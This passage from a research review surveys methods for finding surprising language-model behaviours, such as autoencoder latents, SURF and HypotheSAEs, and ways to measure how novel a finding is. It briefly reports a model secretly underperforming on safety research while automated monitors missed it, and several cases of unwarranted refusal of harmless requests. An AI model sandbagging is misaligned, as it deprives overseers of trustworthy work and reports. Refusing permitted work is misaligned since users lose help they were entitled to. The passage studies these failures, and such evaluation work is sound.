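4. It takes up to 200 latents with the largest differences, ignoring any of three percentage points or less. A language model writes a new label for each one.
5. A language model reads the labels, with examples, and condenses them into at most ten hypotheses.
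6. A judge model looks for each hypothesized property in every answer, which gives a verified difference in frequency.

For example, if a latent for tables is active in 50% of the target model's answers and in 12% and 9% of two other models' answers, its difference is 38 percentage points. The reader is also a language model, but it doesn't write anything. Up to the fourth step, no model has described a behavior in words for this comparison.

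The researchers compared this with two describers that worked alone. Both read the models' answers to each prompt side by side and listed the differences. One then summarized its lists in batches, while the other clustered them and named the clusters, much as the common pipeline does.

The autoencoder's hypotheses had larger verified differences on average. They also tended to be more specific, such as "asking clarifying question", while the describers' tended to be broad, such as "flawed reasoning". The whole autoencoder process used 3.5 million tokens to compare each of three models with the rest of a group of frontier models, while the describers used 25.3 and 27.5 million. In comparisons of just two sets of answers, the describers used only about twice as many tokens as the autoencoder process. Most of the difference in tokens arises because the autoencoder processes each answer only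 once, however many comparisons follow.

Some individual results show details that are lost in the averages. Each number below is the verified difference, in percentage points, between the target model and the next-highest model. A dash means the method's list of confirmed hypotheses has no clear equivalent.

| Behavior | Autoencoder | Describer with clustering | Describer with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
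| Gemini 2.5 Pro opens with an eager phrase such as "Of course!" | 50.9 | 13.1 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B uses tables | 38.1 | 34.6 | 7.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B's text contains garbled characters | 35.4 | – | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B adds a short "TL;DR" summary | – | 16.8 | 16.6 |

Gemini's opening phrases are the best evidence for finding patterns first. The clustering describer also noticed something about the openings, but called them "conversational, engaging, and often reassuring or appreciative", and the judge found a much smaller difference for that description. This is similar to reporting the seventh item as "engaging tone". A describer would also be unlikely to list the garbled characters from habit, though they may come from how the answers were stored, not from the model.

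But the describers came close to the autoencoder on tables, and the clustering describer matched it on Grok-4's closing offers of help. Both describers also reported the "TL;DR" summaries, which are missing from the autoencoder's list. The measure also favors the autoencoder method, because the researchers score it on differences in frequency and it picks latents by the same criterion.

The advantage shrank when there were only two sets of answers to compare. The autoencoder's hypotheses passed the judge's check about as often as the describers' did, and together they covered a similar or slightly smaller share of the answers. When Jiang and colleagues used collections with a known difference, simply asking GPT-5 for the main difference worked better than the autoencoder method on film genres (0.90 against 0.75 for similarity to the true answer) and about equally well on changes of tone (0.78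 against 0.80).

### Pairs that do not normally go together

An autoencoder can also look for two properties that occur together more often than they should. Jiang and colleagues measure this with *normalized pointwise mutual information* (NPMI). For latents *i* and *j*,

NPMI(*i*, *j*) = ln[*P*(*i*, *j*) / (*P*(*i*) *P*(*j*))] / −ln *P*(*i*, *j*)

where *P*(*i*) is the share of texts in which *i* is active and *P*(*i*, *j*) the share in which both are. The fraction inside the first logarithm compares how often the two latents occur together with how often they would by chance. Dividing by −ln *P*(*i*, *j*) keeps the result between −1 and 1, with 0 for unrelated latents and 1 for latents that occur only together.

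Suppose that in 1,000 texts, a latent for Croatian is active in 12, a latent for emojis is active in 20, and the two are active together in 10. By chance, they would overlap in 0.24 texts on average, so they occur together about 42 times as often as expected. Their NPMI is ln 41.7 / −ln 0.01 = 3.73 / 4.61 = 0.81. Two common latents that are each active in 500 texts and overlap in 300 score only 0.15, because they would overlap in 250 by chance.

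The measure is unreliable for rare latents. Two latents that are each active in only one text get a perfect score of 1 if they happen to share that text. With 65,536 latents there are about 2.1 billion pairs, so such coincidences are bound to be common unless researchers leave out the rarest latents.

Most high-scoring pairs, such as "dog" and "pet", are boring. To remove them, the researchers embed each latent's label and keep only the pairs whose labels differ in meaning. "Croatian text" and "emojis" would pass this filter.

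To test the method, researchers added ten odd texts per pattern to 990 ordinary ones from the Pile, a large public collection. The three patterns were Croatian text full of emojis, baseball rules explained in slang, and conservative opinions on economics in an academic style. The autoencoder recovered pairs of latents that matched the patterns.

They gave a describer the same collection with the texts in ten different orders, each time asking for up to ten correlations, "even if small". The describer found one pattern in eight of the orders, but two others in only one order each. They had set the describer to avoid random variation in its answers, so the order of the texts was enough to change what it reported.

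In a larger run with 10,000 texts, the describer read ten batches of 1,000. The table shows how many batches it found each pattern in. The third pattern is counted twice, once for the link between economics and an academic style and once for the link between economics and conservative views.

| Planted pattern | 20 planted texts | 50 planted texts | 100 planted texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
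| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic style | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservative views | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The describer found conservative economics more often than Croatian with emojis, which would make sense if prior expectations strongly influenced its descriptions. But four patterns are too few to establish that influence, and the result for baseball slang doesn't obviously fit.

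The autoencoder recovered the patterns even when only ten of the 10,000 texts were planted. Part of its advantage is that it processes the whole collection together, while the describer works in batches. With 20 planted texts, an average batch contained only two of them, which gave the describer very little evidence of a pattern.

The scoring also favored the autoencoder. A pair counted as a match if its labels contained certain keywords, and "Russian" or "Slavic" was accepted for Croatian. The matching pairs could be anywhere in a long list of candidates, while the describer could name only ten per batch. The researchers knew which pairs to look for, but someone searching for an unknown pattern would have to read the whole list.

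On real comments from news sites, the autoencoder's pairs generally held up better than the describer's when a judge checked them. For example, the describer proposed that complaints about media bias or "fake news" go together with discussion of Russian interference in elections, but the judge found no comment in its sample that contained both. Although the describer had read the comments, this pair sounds like a sensible guess from general knowledge of American politics.

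### Where the prior comes back

The search doesn't depend on a describer's expectations, but a language model still has to label what the search finds, and the label can be wrong even when the pattern is real. For example, when Jiang and colleagues compared ordinary answers with versions rewritten to sound imaginative, the top latent had the label "Groups gathering to share stories and experiences, especially in atmospheric or mysterious contexts".

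Labeling a latent is still easier than describing a pile of answers. The model is given ten positive and ten negative examples side by side, with the words that activated the latent marked. A habit shared by all ten positive examples is much harder to overlook than one in a single answer. However, the instructions call for a concise, unified property and not a list, which could lead the model to replace an odd combination with one familiar idea.

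A poor label can also make a good latent look bad. Researchers usually score a label by how well it lets a language model predict where the latent will be active. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that this makes it hard to separate the quality of the label from that of the latent. A latent that tracks a behavior that has no name might get a low score and look like noise. Jiang and colleagues tell the model that writes the final hypotheses to disregard latents whose labels don't fit the marked words, which is a reasonable precaution but would remove such a latent.

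The researchers found existing labels for 61,521 of the 65,536 latents, which leaves about 4,000, or 6%, without one. They suggest this may be because Goodfire, the company that trained the autoencoder, had removed many harmful features, the kind many safety researchers most want to find.

Labels matter even more in the search for pairs. The filter for dissimilar meanings compares labels, so two latents for the same thing can pass it if one has a bad label. The researchers also had a language model discard pairs with labels about syntax because they considered these less interesting. This step might well discard a pair such as "numbered lists" and "question marks".

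The prior can influence the results most at the last step of the comparison of models. A language model receives up to 200 labeled latents and the question "What are the most significant, interesting differences?", and it writes at most ten hypotheses. Many of the latents overlap, so this step discards fewer than 190 distinct findings. But it could easily leave out a strange and apparently trivial habit, as could the Gemini project's ranking.

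So the prior has less influence than it has on a describer working alone, but more than the phrase "finding patterns first" suggests. Counting determines which candidates exist, but the prior can still affect what they are called and which of them a reader sees. Researchers could measure its effect on selection by shuffling the differences in frequency among the same 200 latents and having the model choose ten hypotheses again. If it chose mostly the same ones, its preferences would explain much of the selection.

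### What a fixed set of latents leaves out

The autoencoder does not rely on the describer's expectations, but its vocabulary of latents is limited. Goodfire trained it on a million chats between people and AI models, so a behavior that was rare in those chats may have no latent. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the training data affect which hypotheses are possible. They also mention *feature absorption*, in which a broad latent stays inactive on some texts because a narrower one activates instead, so counts for the broad latent are too low. They could only use texts of under 2,048 tokens, which excludes most long transcripts of AI agents at work.

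The seventh-item habit would probably be hard to find with this method. There is unlikely to be a latent for questions in the seventh item of a list, so the habit would have to show up through a more general latent for questions to the reader. Suppose 40% of each model's answers contain an ordinary question to the reader, and the target model also puts one in the seventh item of a list in 5% of its answers. If the two are independent, the latent is active in 43% of the target model's answers and 40% of the other model's. That three-point difference is too small for the method to list the latent.

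Even if the latent were selected, only about one in nine of the answers that activate it would contain the habit, so the labeling model's ten examples would include roughly one case. Keeping only each latent's highest activation also discards where in the answer it occurred. The latents would show that an answer contains a list and a question, but not that the question is inside the list.

The same vocabulary can help when researchers know roughly what kind of pattern they want to find. Jiang and colleagues grouped 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems. Ordinary embeddings sorted them by topic, such as money or time, even when the instructions asked for groups based on reasoning style. The researchers then kept only the 500 latents whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning". This grouped the solutions by how they were written, with "First" and "Then" in one group and "so"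 and "since" in another. The researchers had to choose to look at reasoning, but they didn't have to name the groups in advance.

### Learning the patterns from the data at hand

HypotheSAEs, a method from Movva and colleagues, avoids some of these problems. It looks for features of a text that predict an outcome, such as whether a headline gets clicks or which party a speaker in Congress belongs to. It could be applied to AI outputs with the model that wrote each text as the outcome.

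The researchers first train a small autoencoder, with roughly 1,000 latents, on embeddings of the texts they are studying, so the latents are specific to those texts. Then they fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. They adjust the penalty until the desired number of latents is left, for example 20. GPT-4o labels these latents only after they have been selected, and it isn't asked which patterns are interesting.

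Because the latents are fixed before the selection, researchers can also change the statistics without involving a language model. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) does this to account for further variables. For AI outputs, one such variable might be the topic of the question. If a model hedges more on medical questions and less on legal ones, the two differences could cancel out in a simple overall comparison, and accounting for topic would help reveal them.

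HypotheSAEs also checks its labels. GPT-4o writes three labels for each latent, and a smaller model applies each one to 100 texts that activate the latent strongly and 100 that activate it weakly. The method keeps the label that best separates the two groups. Suppose a latent did track questions in the seventh item. "Engaging tone" might fit all 100 strong examples and 60 of the weak ones, giving it an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.77. An exact label would score close to 1, so the method would keep that one instead. But if all three labels were vague, the method would still keep the one that scored highest.

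Movva and colleagues give a mathematical reason to care about this. Let *S* be the gap in the average outcome between texts with and without a feature, where the outcome lies between 0 and 1. They prove that

*S*(label) ≥ *S*(latent) − δ

with

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (share of texts without the feature)

Precision is how often the latent is active when the label applies, and recall is how often the label applies when the latent is active. If the label and the latent are missing from different shares of the texts, the formula uses the smaller share. Suppose the latent's gap is 0.30 and the latent and label each apply to 5% of the texts. If precision and recall are both 0.9, δ is about 0.11 and the label keeps a gap of at least 0.19. If both are 0.6, δ is 0.42, which is larger than the latent's gap, so the formula no longer guarantees that the label is predictive. A predictive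 latent therefore guarantees a predictive description only if the label is very accurate.

To test the method, the researchers generated 20 hypotheses for each of three collections: headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress. They counted the hypotheses that still predicted the outcome on new texts when all 20 were used together, which penalizes repetition. For HypotheSAEs, 45 of the 60 hypotheses passed, compared with 20 for HypoGeniC, which relies on prompting alone.

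In the congressional speeches, HypoGeniC reported that Republicans focus on national security and immigration enforcement, and that Democrats discuss healthcare and civil rights. A language model could generate those descriptions without reading the speeches. HypotheSAEs also found some familiar themes, but it found a pattern few people would guess as well. In these speeches, speakers who used the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" were more likely to be Republicans. This is probably because the speeches date from 2005 to 2007, when Republicans controlled Congress and so handled more of its routine business.

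The comparison isn't entirely fair to prompting. HypoGeniC used its default model, GPT-4o-mini, to propose hypotheses, while the stronger GPT-4o wrote the labels for HypotheSAEs. HypoGeniC also ran on at most 20,000 texts per collection because of its cost, although that was far more than in its own original tests. Its hypotheses did predict restaurant ratings slightly better than those from HypotheSAEs, but some did so by practically restating the rating, as in "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience".

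Two other methods in the test found patterns before naming them. BERTopic, which clusters embeddings and then has a language model name the clusters, had 23 successes. NLParam, which trains a small network to predict the outcome and then labels its units, had 24. Both are barely ahead of prompting alone, so finding patterns first is not enough. Having many narrow candidates to choose from seems to matter more, and neither BERTopic's clusters nor NLParam's few units provide them.

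According to Peng and colleagues, human raters also found the hypotheses from HypotheSAEs more helpful than those from the other methods. Because a helpful hypothesis can still be familiar, Movva and colleagues also compared their results with earlier research. On headlines, all 15 of their successful hypotheses still predicted clicks after controlling for five that an earlier team had found with a language model. On speeches, 28 of 33 remained predictive after controlling for 300 partisan phrases from a well-known study. Most of the hypotheses therefore add to what the earlier researchers had reported, though these comparisons don't show whether GPT-4o could have guessed them.

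## How surprising were the discoveries that have been reported?

In the studies that reported the best-known discoveries, no one had the describer guess the results blind, so readers have to judge how surprising the discoveries are from other evidence. Useful evidence includes who or what noticed a behavior first, whether anyone had already listed it, in which of the four senses it was new, and how the researchers checked it.

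### Behaviors that people noticed first

ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin" is a useful comparison because it was mostly people who noticed it. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. In response, OpenAI checked for specific verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include both words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming.

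"Overfamiliar" was a fair description, much like "engaging tone", but nobody could have fixed the fault from that description alone. The check covered specific words, so it probably found the goblins only because one researcher had suggested looking for them.

Users and staff noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation pointed to the optional "Nerdy" personality. It produced one response in 40 but two-thirds of the mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response without it. OpenAI then had Codex, its coding agent, compare training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the data sets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creatures higher.

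During training, mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy personality as in answers with it. OpenAI thinks later training can spread such a habit, especially when developers reuse a model's own answers as training data. A search of GPT-5.5's training data also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The additional creatures were a further discovery, but an easy one once people knew to look for creatures. A language model helped investigate only after people had supplied the word.

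A describer reading one answer at a time would have had little chance of finding the habit, because the increase is visible only to someone who counts across many answers. A single "little goblin" in a metaphor looks harmless, and "playful metaphors" would be an accurate label for it.

OpenAI has also reported a more serious case, in which one of its newer models did weaker work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff noticed this, but the company's automated monitors mostly missed it. AI researchers already called deliberate underperformance "sandbagging", so a missing concept doesn't explain the monitors' failure. A more likely reason is that weak work in a single transcript looks like an honest failure, and the pattern becomes clear only when someone compares it with similar work on other subjects.

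### Oddities that nobody was looking for

Jiang and colleagues searched 10,000 training examples for Tulu-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for pairs of latents that occur together. The search found a correlation they had not noticed, between latents for math, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompts and latents for hope in the answers. When they read the examples, they found that many answers to math problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". A describer given the task of finding such correlations missed this one.

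They then checked whether Tulu-3 had learned it. On new prompts, the model used the phrase, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from the same family, never did. The phrase tended to appear when a problem had several parts and featured a character. It also sometimes appeared in answers to coding questions that had both features.

The phrase wasn't new to everyone, because someone had written it on purpose. Jiang and colleagues found it in the paper on how the data set was built, where it was a formatting instruction to the language model that generated the data. It is unclear whether whoever wrote it wanted Tulu-3 to learn it.

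Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) also report the phrase in *Chunky Post-Training*. They found the pattern in over 100,000 training examples, and 93% of the prompts with parts numbered 1 and 2 had an answer containing it. They cite Jiang and colleagues, so this may not be an independent discovery, but their experiment is much better evidence of the cause. Models they trained on the same data with the phrase removed never used it.

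Jiang and colleagues had a weaker check on their other odd finding. It concerns LLaVA-Next, a model for images and text whose language component was made by further training a text model called Vicuna. LLaVA-Next added stray phrases with words like "nobody" or "everybody" more often than Vicuna did, by 8.6 percentage points. In the published example, it turns down a sexual request in stock language and then adds "nobody likes a dirty talker". These phrases are labeled nonsensical, although this one makes sense and is merely out of place. A judge model's counts support the difference in frequency but don't show what triggers the phrases.

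Pope and colleagues attribute the drift toward Albania, Belarus and the USSR to the ten facts they had edited into the model, which is plausible, but no experiment has confirmed it. The describer, GPT-5, can't have inferred the drift from the edits, because its instructions didn't mention them. One could test the cause directly by editing in ten facts about Peru and seeing whether the model drifts toward Peru.

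The same comparison produced two other unexpected reports. The edited model tended to treat prompts as assessments, adding diagnostic labels and rating scales, and it was more likely to justify harm or deception. Pope and colleagues suspect that the assessments come from the question format of the data they used for editing, but they don't propose a specific cause for the ethical change.

BehaviorBox starts by comparing the probabilities that two models give to the same words. Tjuatja and Neubig recorded these probabilities for pairs of models over about 80 million words of existing text. The probabilities made up 70% of the magnitude of an autoencoder's input, which made it more likely to group words that one model predicted better. Claude then labeled the groups, and the researchers rewrote labels that were slightly wrong and discarded groups that made no sense.

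Larger versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 were better than smaller ones at archaic spellings and vernacular. Larger models are already known to handle rare material better, but few people would have listed old spellings in advance. Some other groups were stranger. For example, a basic OLMo model was better than its further-trained version at predicting "Very Young Man", the name of a character in a story. No describer would guess that without seeing the data, but it probably reflects one book in the collection rather than anything general about the model.

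Predicting a word in someone else's text is also different from using it. Tjuatja and Neubig therefore had the larger Llama and OLMo models write freely and tested eight strings that one of them had predicted better. Six showed a significant difference in the expected direction across 500 texts from each model. "Morrow", as in "to-morrow", didn't occur in those texts, so they searched 5,000 and found it 20 times in Llama's and never in OLMo's. That result is suggestive, but a single old-fashioned story could account for several of the 20. The experiment also compares two families of models, so it doesn't test the finding about size.

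### Familiar behaviors with unfamiliar triggers

Murray and colleagues start with a behavior that is already on a list and search for prompts that trigger it. Their tool, SURF, takes a written description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right, and works as follows:

1. It draws up to five attributes from a long list, such as "The query is in Russian", and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them.
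2. The target model answers, and a judge model scores the failure from 0 to 100.
3. SURF keeps the prompts with the highest scores. It gives each attribute a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that have it.
4. It draws attributes for the next round in proportion to these weights, then repeats the process.

For example, an attribute shared by three kept prompts with scores of 90, 80 and 70 has a weight of 240. An attribute that appears in only one kept prompt, with a score of 90, has a weight of 90, so SURF draws it less than half as often.

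The reported behaviors are familiar, but what triggers them can be startling. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a parent's message about a child locked in a room as an amusing riddle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request that mentioned vouchers and invoices, apparently because it suspected fraud. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that "the behaviors themselves are standard". Any model asked to describe AI behavior could list contradiction, riddle-solving and refusal without reading a single answer, but it would be unlikely to guess these triggers.

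The sums also show how hard it can be to describe a trigger. Murray and colleagues asked Haiku each version of a question 20 times. It always said no to "Is 2+5=7?" and never to "Isn't 2+5=7?" or "Is (2+5)=7?". It always rejected "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never "Is it true that 2+5=7?". They found no clear pattern in the wording but some pattern in the numbers. Haiku rejected most small sums but tended to accept those with two equal numbers or with one number double the other. The label "denies correct sums" is accurate, but nobody could use it to predict which questions Haiku will get wrong.

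Tulu-3 sometimes answered ordinary requests with computer code when the requests contained formal vocabulary. Its training data are public, so Murray and colleagues could use a second tool, TURF, to search them for triggers like this one. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of these uses are in one collection of coding exercises.

Tulu-3 also denied true statements about inventors. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he had not. About 250 training examples had taught it to reject false claims in questions of the same form, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. Murray and colleagues tested the cause of this behavior directly by training with fewer of these examples or by adding examples about real inventions. Either change reduced the false denials.

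TURF uses two models to keep labels from merely restating the description of a failure. When a single model was given both the answer and the description, it tended to return labels such as "didn't follow instructions". Murray and colleagues therefore have one model list ten features of the answer without seeing the description. Another model, which is given the description, picks the three features most responsible for the failure.

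Jiang and colleagues found a similar pairing in successive OpenAI models. With each generation, answers to role-play prompts more often personified objects. The researchers tested this trend on 185 new role-play prompts written with the help of GPT-4o, using a model to judge the answers. The trend held, and GPT-5 personified objects almost every time.

### Familiar categories presented as new

Jiang and colleagues also describe Grok-4's tendency to clarify ambiguities as surprising. When a riddle about eggs in a carton ended by asking how many were left in "the basket", Grok-4 pointed out that no basket had been mentioned and went through several readings. It clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than any of nine other frontier models. The category is ordinary, and a describer could easily propose it without seeing any responses. The finding is still informative about Grok-4,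 because a describer couldn't identify which of the ten models clarifies most often without seeing their responses.

The distilled model that Pope and colleagues studied is an even weaker case. Developers had trained it on written reasoning, so finding that it answered step by step was reassuring, but not a discovery.

Sobhani, Zhong and colleagues (2025) make a broader claim of novelty in *Language Models can Categorize System Inputs for Performance Analysis*. They had language models propose categories of user requests, discard the ambiguous ones and work out how well a target model did on each of the rest. They believe many of the categories are novel because they knew of no earlier work that compared models on them, and because two simpler methods, listing predictive words and clustering the requests, showed no meaningful pattern in data on human preferences.

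Two of Sobhani and colleagues' categories for coding tasks are "Network Operations" and "Web Scraping and API Interaction". Both are standard kinds of programming, and a describer would probably include them if asked to list kinds of programming. One of the simpler methods also came close to finding them. The words it found to predict GPT-4o's failures included "urllib", a Python tool for web requests, and Sobhani and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has trouble with network requests.

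CodeLlama-70B's lead over GPT-4o on network tasks and web scraping could still be surprising, since it scored 11 points lower overall, but the lead seems to depend on one task in each category. CodeLlama-70B scored 38.98% on network tasks and GPT-4o scored 37.29%, which match 23 and 22 correct answers out of 59. Their web scraping scores, 41.67% and 39.58%, match 20 and 19 out of 48. GPT-4o's difficulty with such tasks is much clearer, since it scored 60.48% overall and both drops are statistically significant.

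*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) also found familiar categories, this time in the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots. The researchers adapted the autoencoder method from HypotheSAEs, an earlier project also led by Movva. They trained an autoencoder with 32 latents on the differences between the embeddings of paired answers, then had GPT-5 label the latents. They used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

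On LMArena, a site where users choose between two answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Refusal is one of the most familiar categories of AI behavior, and the problem was partly known. Movva and colleagues cite earlier evidence that training on LMArena's ratings makes models less safe. They also cite another team that had also found that many of the ratings conflict with safety.

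Their main addition was to identify particular ratings responsible for the problem. They reversed the 1,000 ratings in which this feature was strongest, then trained a reward model, which predicts which answer people will prefer. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other scores held up.

A more surprising result came from Community Alignment, another collection of ratings, where an emphasis on sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. The examples suggest that these answers brought up sustainability when it had nothing to do with the question. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political center or on the left. The result was surprising partly because the label was vague, and far fewer readers would be surprised if it had been "brings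 up sustainability where it is irrelevant."

### Words or pairings

The table compares the main cases. The column on blind guesses is a judgment, since nobody has tested them.

| Finding | Noticed first by | On a list beforehand? | Would a describer guess it blind? | Strongest check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins in ChatGPT | Users and staff | One researcher suggested the word | Very unlikely | Counts, then a comparison of rewards |
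| "I hope it is correct" in Tulu-3 | Autoencoder | In an instruction for generating data | Very unlikely | Training without the phrase |
| "Nobody" phrases in LLaVA-Next | Autoencoder | None known | Very unlikely | A judge model's counts |
| Albania, Belarus and the USSR | Describer | None known | Very unlikely | Validation on new answers |
| Archaic spellings | Word probabilities and autoencoder | None known | Unlikely | Partial check on free text |
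| Denial of correct sums | SURF | The behavior, but not the trigger | The behavior, but not the trigger | Repeated and reworded questions |
| Dislike of refusals on LMArena | Earlier researchers | Yes | Likely | Training with reversed ratings |
| Grok-4 clarifying ambiguities | Autoencoder | None known | The category, but not the model | A judge model's counts |
| GPT-4o's weakness in network tasks | Describer | No predefined category in the study | The category, but not the score | Test results |

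None of these findings involves a new word, and almost none involves a new concept. Nobody has fully described how the sums that Haiku accepts differ from those it rejects, so that difference may be an exception.

Most of the surprise comes from the pairing of a familiar kind of prompt with a familiar kind of response. A describer with 1,000 labels for prompts and 1,000 for responses can form a million pairs, so it is very unlikely to guess a particular pair even if it has both labels. "Math problem with several parts" and "expresses hope" might both be on a long no-data list, but hardly any describer would pair them. A describer can therefore make real discoveries with familiar labels, as long as it reports both the prompt and the response. Many pipelines report only the response, which makes "expresses hope" look like a remark about tone.

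Testing a million pairs can also produce many coincidental matches. If a test wrongly passes one false pair in 1,000, about 1,000 false pairs will pass. TURF has a related weakness. It looks for the feature of a prompt that most often accompanies a behavior in the training data, but it doesn't adjust for how common that feature is overall, so it could pick a feature just because it is very common. The experiments with "I hope it is correct" and the inventors are valuable here because, in both, Murray and colleagues changed the suspected cause and the behavior changed too.

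### Hindsight

A discovery often looks less surprising once someone has explained it. After reading that OpenAI rewarded metaphors with creatures, most people would expect more mentions of goblins, but OpenAI designed the reward and didn't foresee them. Similarly, Pope and colleagues write that the distilled model's firmer rejection of harm makes sense "in hindsight", which doesn't show that people would have predicted it.

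Hindsight can also make an explanation look better than it is. If each of ten edited facts brings to mind 20 related people, places and subjects, up to 200 topics would look like spillover from the edits, and a model that drifted toward any of them would seem to confirm the explanation. The link to Albania is still convincing because Albania is such a rare topic. The link between the assessments and the format of the editing data is much weaker, and Pope and colleagues offer it only as a hypothesis.

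Murray and colleagues argue that many surprising behaviors reflect patterns in the training data that developers didn't intend to include. If so, how surprising a behavior seems depends largely on how well the observer knows the data. Someone who had read the formatting instruction for Tulu-3's data might have expected "I hope it is correct". But the 250 examples about false inventions were among about 940,000, and no developer can be expected to remember them all. Discovering a behavior can therefore be useful to the people who trained the model, even if they could in principle have predicted it from the data.

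### Selective reporting

Researchers publish their most striking examples, and some tools search for them. At typical settings, SURF, one such tool, can try about 108,000 prompts for one behavior (15 parallel searches of up to 20 rounds, with 360 prompts in each round). The judge's instructions favor surprising responses, and Murray and colleagues report on the top 75 results. For GPT-5.1, all 75 showed an unwarranted refusal. This shows that a long search can find 75 harmless requests that GPT-5.1 refuses, not that it refuses most of them. The same search found almost no unwarranted refusals by Opus 4.5.

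The failures are repeatable. Murray and colleagues reworded the top 45 prompts from several searches in 20 ways and collected 100 answers to each version, and the failures usually recurred in tens of percent of the answers. But they mostly tested the models without the standing instructions that companies add in their own products. When they added Anthropic's published instructions for Claude, the failures became much less frequent, so we can't infer from these examples how often users will see such failures.

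The number of ordinary findings also matters. If a tool returns 300 validated descriptions and six are striking, its users have to read 50 descriptions, on average, for each striking one. A paper that presents only those six makes it look as if the tool returned nothing else. Movva and colleagues say that their main table is a sample of "qualitatively interesting" features. It contains 20 features, while 47 significantly predicted people's choices across the five main collections. They list the features they discuss in an appendix. Three outside researchers rated 41 of the 47 as helpful but weren't asked which ones they would have expected.

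Jiang and colleagues have less room to choose what to show because they present the top-ranked differences from each kind of comparison, although they picked Grok-4 from the three models they had compared with the rest. Pope and colleagues release every validated description from every run, so a reader could count how many are surprising.

Papers are also more likely to be published about tools that found something odd than about tools that reported only long answers and bulleted lists. The cases that people noticed first are no more representative. OpenAI wrote about the goblins after they had become common and funny enough for employees to keep reporting them. Quirks that no person or tool noticed don't get published, so these examples can't show whether people or describers miss more.

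## How can the novelty of a category be measured?

It is still a matter of opinion whether a describer would have guessed "I hope it is correct" or the drift toward Albania, but researchers could test this by asking a describer to guess. Several proposals turn novelty into a number, though they measure different things. Most come from work on scientific hypotheses and need some adapting before they can be used on descriptions of AI behavior.

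### Withholding and shuffling the outputs

The no-data baseline is the simplest measure. Researchers collect many lists that the describer writes without seeing the outputs, and compare them with lists it writes after reading them. One way to score a category *c* is

lift(*c*) = share of informed lists that contain *c* − share of blind lists that contain *c*

Suppose researchers collect 50 blind lists and 50 informed ones. Flattery appears on 40 of the blind lists and 45 of the informed ones, so its lift is 10 percentage points. "Questions inside lists" appears on none of the blind lists and 20 of the informed ones, so its lift is 40 points.

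The describer may still be able to guess a category that appears in none of its 50 blind lists. If it offers a category 5.8% of the time, all 50 lists will miss it one time in 20. Researchers would need about 300 blind lists to have the same chance of missing a category that it offers 1% of the time. Generating that many takes little compute, since the describer has nothing to read.

Deciding what counts as a match is the hard part. If a blind list includes "asks the user questions", a lenient judge will count "the seventh item is a question" as already guessed, but a strict judge won't. HypoBench used a lenient rule, which may partly explain why its blind describers did so well.

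Researchers can avoid some of this by measuring prediction instead of wording. They would first see how well a judge can tell two models apart using everything on the blind lists, then add the new category and see how much the judge improves. If "asks the user questions" already does the job, the seventh item adds nothing. If it doesn't, the improvement is a measure of what the describer got from the outputs. (Movva and colleagues did something similar when they controlled for the findings of earlier teams.)

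Another control is to shuffle the labels that show which model wrote each answer. The describer still reads real answers, but the difference between the models is gone. For example, "Model A uses more tables" might appear on 10% of the describer's lists when it sees no answers, 40% when it sees shuffled answers and 90% when it sees correctly labeled answers. The rise from 10% to 40% would come from seeing that the answers contain tables, and the rise from 40% to 90% from the actual difference between the models.

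The clearest uses of these controls are in studies of subjects other than AI behavior. HypoBench withheld its examples for questions such as which headline gets more clicks, and Li and colleagues shuffled the details of imaginary people. Blandfort and Pawar came closer by asking models about "capable AI agents in general", but the models predicted test results rather than naming categories.

### Bayesian surprise

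A no-data list shows which categories a describer produces, but not how likely it would rate each one. Toxicity might be on most no-data lists even if the describer would rate it as unlikely in the model being described. If that model's outputs did turn out to be toxic, the finding would be surprising even though the category is familiar.

A *surprise score* deals with this second kind of expectation. It measures how far the evidence moves the probability that a model gives to a finished statement. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) presents a system built around such a score. AutoDiscovery receives a data set but no research question. Language models propose a hypothesis, write code to test it on the data, and interpret the result. The system then chooses which line of hypotheses to extend, preferring those that have produced surprises.

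It calculates surprise as follows:

1. It asks a model *n* times whether the hypothesis is true, without showing the result of the test, and counts the yes answers, *k*<sub>prior</sub>.
2. It shows the model the result, asks *n* more times and counts again, *k*<sub>post</sub>.
3. It turns the counts into two Beta distributions, which are curves over the possible probabilities from 0 to 1:

   prior = Beta(1 + *k*<sub>prior</sub>, 1 + *n* − *k*<sub>prior</sub>)

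   posterior = Beta(1 + *k*<sub>prior</sub> + *k*<sub>post</sub>, 1 + 2*n* − *k*<sub>prior</sub> − *k*<sub>post</sub>)

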